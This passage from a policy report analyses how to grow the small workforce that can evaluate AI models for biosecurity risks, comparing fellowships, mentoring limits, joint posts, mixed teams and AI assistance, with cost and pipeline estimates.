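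ERA has supported more than 200 fellows across all its programmes. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names some who now work at UK AISI, RAND and Coefficient Giving, but a success rate can't be calculated from a list of successes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay tried to calculate one from 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay judged by eye which jobs counted and warns that the figure is only rough. It also covers only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. Of the 84 ERA alumni in the data, 17 went on to another fellowship, so one fellowship is not always enough to get a job.

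The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is larger and less intensive. Mentees work remotely for three months, usually 5 to 20 hours a week, and don't need research experience. SPAR's spring 2026 round, which had more than 130 projects, was its first to include biosecurity.

Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, reported in September 2026 that about 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked the results by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative but doesn't say how many of the 80 work on biosecurity. SPAR had 309 mentees in autumn 2025 and has since grown to more than 400. Even if all 80 had come from two rounds of those sizes, they would be about one in nine participants. Many mentees, though, are students who may not be looking for full-time work yet.

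The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, in Massachusetts, is at an earlier stage. Its job advert *Program Lead, AIxBio* was for someone to start in May 2026, design a fellowship on AI and biology from scratch and work out how to measure its results. Another advert, *Research Manager, AIxBio*, mentions reading groups and workshops. The successes described in these adverts come from the organisation's AI safety fellowship, whose fellows published papers at machine-learning conferences. That fellowship lasts nine weeks and pays $10,000, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. Its record is encouraging, but machine learning is easier to teach to people who already program than to virologists.

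More money for biosecurity training may not produce many people who can assess AI models. Abbey, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, wrote that a handful of programmes on AI and biology already existed, and asked for more training in four other areas: protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation, early warning, and rapid medical countermeasures. Pivotal, known for its AI safety fellowships, has launched a nine-week biodefence fellowship for at least 20 people, with AI and biology as one of eight project areas.

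Pivotal argues that a single cohort of 20 could greatly expand a field with only about 160 full-time workers. The cohort would add an eighth to that total, but only for nine weeks. If 30% of them stayed, the field would keep six people, some of whom would work on masks or air filters rather than machine learning.

### Longer schemes at universities and institutes

Research institutes and universities offer longer training, but most of it is about biology in general. In 2026 the Arc Institute, one of the developers of Evo 2, chose 13 undergraduates in five teams from more than 300 applications. Arc Institute's *Introducing the 2026 Arc AIxBio Fellows* says that each team will work on its project with one mentor for 6 to 12 months. One team is building on Evo 2 to predict how genes are regulated in different cell types, and another wants to detect bacteria inside tissue. None of the projects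 is about biosecurity, but a student who has spent a year finding out where Evo 2 fails would be a promising recruit for a team that tests design tools.

At the University of Texas, Texas Biologics' *2026 Charles W Smith Jr Graduate Fellowship in AI ML for Biosciences* pays graduate students $40,000 for 12 months, covers their tuition, and provides $7,500 for research and travel, plus computing time. Fellows are expected to bring computing skills, and a collaborating laboratory to bring the biological question. Texas Biologics has named its 2026 fellows, but it will take years to see what careers they have.

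The Cancer Research Institute's postdoctoral award in immunology and data science is worth $243,000 over three years. Applicants should ideally have two mentors, one from each field, though one mentor proficient in both is acceptable, according to OncoDaily's *CRI Immuno-Informatics Postdoctoral Fellowship*. Biosecurity programmes could copy the two-mentor arrangement. A virologist and a machine-learning researcher could train someone together even if neither could judge the other's half of the project.

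### Why mentors limit growth

In late 2025 MATS, an American nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees reported plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even with enough money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality drops. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and the interviews were mainly about technical AI safety. The shortage is probably worse in work that combines AI and biology, because fewer people could be mentors.

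SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, and in autumn 2025 it had nearly four mentees per project. A mentor who gave two hours a week and saw each mentee separately would have about half an hour for each. Toby Webster, a programme director at Sentinel Bio, also offers half an hour a week and says in MATS's *Sentinel Bio* that he can't give detailed help with research or project management. That level of support may suit a fellow who can already work independently, but someone new to a field needs to hear early when an approach won't work.

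New programmes may also draw on the same mentors. Gary Abel, chief scientist of a company that develops DNA screening, has mentored fellows for SPAR, MATS, ERA and a Coefficient Giving scheme, according to MATS's *Gary Abel*. A fifth programme that recruited him would offer new places for fellows without adding a mentor.

If 40 fellows each got two hours of mentoring a week for ten weeks, their mentors would spend 800 hours in total, less than half of one person's working year. But those hours would come from people who also write tests and question new models before release. If each mentor took two fellows, the programme would need 20 mentors, nearly all of the 23 people in the United States who are fluent in both fields under the lowest of the earlier illustrative estimates.

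ERA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative employ research managers to take over some of mentors' work. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative offers $100,000–115,000 for the role and doesn't require a specialist in AI and biology. A good manager can spot a vague plan or a missing comparison, so the mentor has more time for questions that need expert knowledge.

Some programmes save mentors' time by choosing fellows who need less teaching. MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* lists mentors from the Centre for the Governance of AI and SecureBio, and its work on model evaluations calls for fellows with both language-model engineering skills and biosecurity knowledge. Such a fellowship may help talented people find jobs, but it does less to increase the number of people with both kinds of knowledge.

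### How many people a pipeline adds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fellowships train 40 people a year and 30% of them enter the field. That adds 12 people a year. If 10% of those who have entered leave each year, the number remaining after n cohorts is:

N = 12 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

After five cohorts there would be about 49 people, and the total would never pass 120. Halving the share who leave would raise that limit to 240, as would doubling the number of fellowships. Keeping people may therefore be as valuable as training them, and it doesn't use up mentors' time.

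Some of the 12 would have entered the field without a fellowship. Kairos could estimate how many by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. It has many to follow, since SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. If 30% of fellows and 20% of the near misses entered the field, training 40 people would add only four who would not otherwise have entered. If a quarter of those four tested AI models, the programmes would add one tester a year.

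Fellowships work faster than degrees. Assuming a doctorate takes six years, students who start in 2027 will finish in 2033, while fellows who start in 2027 could be in new jobs the same year. Kairos used to think that its most promising participants (for SPAR, perhaps the top tenth) would take one to three years to make a useful contribution, and now estimates five to nine months. Kairos thinks they have sped up mainly because they feel more urgency, and some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs.

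Dropping out of a doctorate is a poor way to become a virologist, because it also means giving up years of laboratory experience. The quickest route to fluency is probably to teach machine learning to people who already know biology. The roughly 15,600 employed Americans with doctorates in microbiological sciences are a large enough pool to start with, and none of them would have to wait until 2033.

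### Joint posts and secondments

Two institutions can also share a researcher. FutureHouse's *Fellows Directory* lists a co-adviser for each of several early-career scientists in its 2026 cohort. One fellow is building machine-learning models of protein structure with Grant Rotskoff, and another works with David Baker, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. The projects are about proteins and treatments, so a fellow could finish one without learning how a virus spreads.

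Brown University runs a scheme closer to a secondment. It places public health professionals for a year with organisations such as the vaccine funder CEPI and the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship*. An AI testing body could use the same arrangement, though Brown's scheme isn't about AI. A virologist could spend a year at UK AISI and then return to the laboratory, which would keep their biology current. Their understanding of machine learning might then fade, as Collins and Evans suspect happens when people lose contact with a field's practitioners.

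Özcan and colleagues propose that governments pair their AI safety institutes with security agencies, which would contribute classified data and practical experience. The institutes would turn the findings into guidance they could share with other countries without revealing weaknesses. This would help with questions about attackers that neither a virologist nor an engineer can answer. It is only a proposal, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it worked.

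UK AISI came close to paired hiring when it advertised for a virologist and a biological-models researcher with the same closing date. Each job could require fewer skills than Anthropic's combined post, so more people would qualify for either one. The arrangement depends on both hires working on the same tests. If the virologist writes questions and the researcher only runs them, nobody checks whether the score supports the report's conclusions.

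### Mixed teams

Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to understand the other. If so, mixed teams are attractive, because a team of ten might need only one or two people who can question both the biology and the machine learning. Nelly Mak could be one of those people at SecureBio. According to MATS's *SecureBio AI*, she did postdoctoral research on HIV and now works on tests of AI models and safeguards against misuse.

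The best example of a mixed team in biosecurity is a Microsoft-led project published in Science in 2025. Microsoft scientists who design proteins with AI worked with DNA suppliers and developers of screening software. They found that the software missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins, and the developers then improved it. The Microsoft scientists understood what the new design tools could produce, while their partners knew how the screening systems made decisions and could change them. Wheeler, the Birmingham researcher who has also advised AI companies, co-wrote the paper.

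This is stronger evidence than a list of alumni, because the team found and reduced a real weakness. But one success doesn't show that mixed teams usually work, or that a few people fluent in both fields would have done worse. Teams whose members fell out or misunderstood each other are less likely to have published anything.

In Anthropic's planning exercise with Frontier Design Group, each of the five biologists had a language-model expert as a partner, so the results don't show how much the partners helped. Measuring that would have required many more biologists, with some working alone.

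Gary Abel's fellows may provide another example. They are meant to study what protein models have learned about how proteins work, to help screening software recognise dangerous functions. Abel asks for a basic understanding of biological molecules, some programming and expertise in at least one relevant field, such as machine learning or biochemistry. These are still plans, but if they work out, people with quite different backgrounds will have contributed to the same safeguard.

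Mixed teams cost more than a single expert. Two people on UK AISI's top salary would cost £290,000 a year. Teams also take time to form, since members first have to meet. According to Braithwaite, more than 90 people attended the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub's symposium on AI and biology in March 2026, and 89% of those who gave feedback said they had made at least one useful connection. Braithwaite was a doctor before she moved into biosecurity, and she gives much of the credit for that move to a weekly working group that included Moulange. Such groups cost almost nothing, though it is hard to know how many careers they change.

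### AI as the missing half

A specialist in biology or machine learning might not need a human partner if an AI model could supply knowledge of the other field. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. In Anthropic's RNA task, a model also matched the best of 57 people who worked on machine learning in biology. Today, at little cost, a virologist could ask such a model to look for test questions that were also in the training data, and a programmer could ask it whether an answer about growing cells made sense.

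Pivotal says the evidence quite consistently suggests that AI helps novices more than experts. If so, it should help specialists most in the field they don't know. But Moulange thinks the biggest gains go to people with intermediate skill, and the novices in Active Site's laboratory study did no better with AI than without it. Active Site is still investigating what determines how much AI helps, including users' skill at getting good answers from a model, according to MATS's *Active Site*.

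The main objection is that somebody has to notice when the model is wrong. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers recognise badly designed AI-written code and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and produce software that someone has to rewrite. A virologist who asks a model to write an evaluation is in much the same position as the junior engineer, and may not notice that the code runs but measures the wrong thing. In biology, testers also found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its mistakes.

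Using a model to check its own answers is riskier still, because it may repeat the mistake that caused an error. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If a different model caught 80% of the errors, four would remain, but if the original model caught only 30%, 14 would remain. A tester who knew no biology could not tell whether the checker had caught 80% or 30%. A model from another company would help, though it may have learned the same mistakes from the same papers.

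One partial solution is to plant known errors in a set of reports and count how many an AI assistant finds. Experts would have to write the reports, but testers could then reuse them on many assistants. The testers would have to keep the reports secret, because an assistant that had seen them in training would look better than it was.

AI may also change which people are worth training. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people in junior technical jobs within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. Short fellowships mostly produce junior people, though Kairos's experience suggests that the best of them still find useful work quickly.

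### Speed, cost and the shortage itself

Training increases the number of people who know both biology and machine learning, while mixed teams and AI assistants make it less important for one person to know both.

| Remedy | Time before it helps | Main cost | Part of the problem it addresses | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship | Months | Stipends, staff and mentors' time | Few people know both fields | About half of one cohort in biosecurity jobs |
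| Doctoral or postdoctoral training | Several years | $40,000 a year plus tuition in Texas; $81,000 a year for the cancer award | Few people know both fields | Funded places, with careers still to come |
| Joint post or secondment | Months to a year | A salary, and coordination between two employers | Experts are in the wrong institutions | Working schemes in protein science and public health |
| Mixed team | Weeks to months, if the specialists are available | Two or more salaries | One person must know both fields | Improved DNA screening software |
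| AI assistance | Immediate | Low, apart from expert checking | One person must know both fields | High scores on biology tests |

A fellowship can cost far more per person it adds to the field than per fellow. MATS gives each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Its autumn 2026 fellowship ran from 28 September to 4 December, at a cost of about $28,600 per fellow before housing, offices and staff. If 30% of fellows entered the field, the cost would be about $95,000 per entrant. If 20% of fellows would have entered anyway, the cost would be $286,000 per extra entrant. By comparison, five years of the Texas stipend and research allowance would cost $237,500 before tuition. A fellowship for AI and biology might need less computing, but the share of fellows who would have entered anyway could easily affect the cost per extra entrant more than the size of the stipend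 does.

None of these remedies would fix a test that was poor because the developer allowed only a week for it. If an employer has more time, a mixed team can also train its own members. A virologist who works beside machine-learning engineers every day could learn to question their work, as Collins did with the physicists, while doing a useful job.
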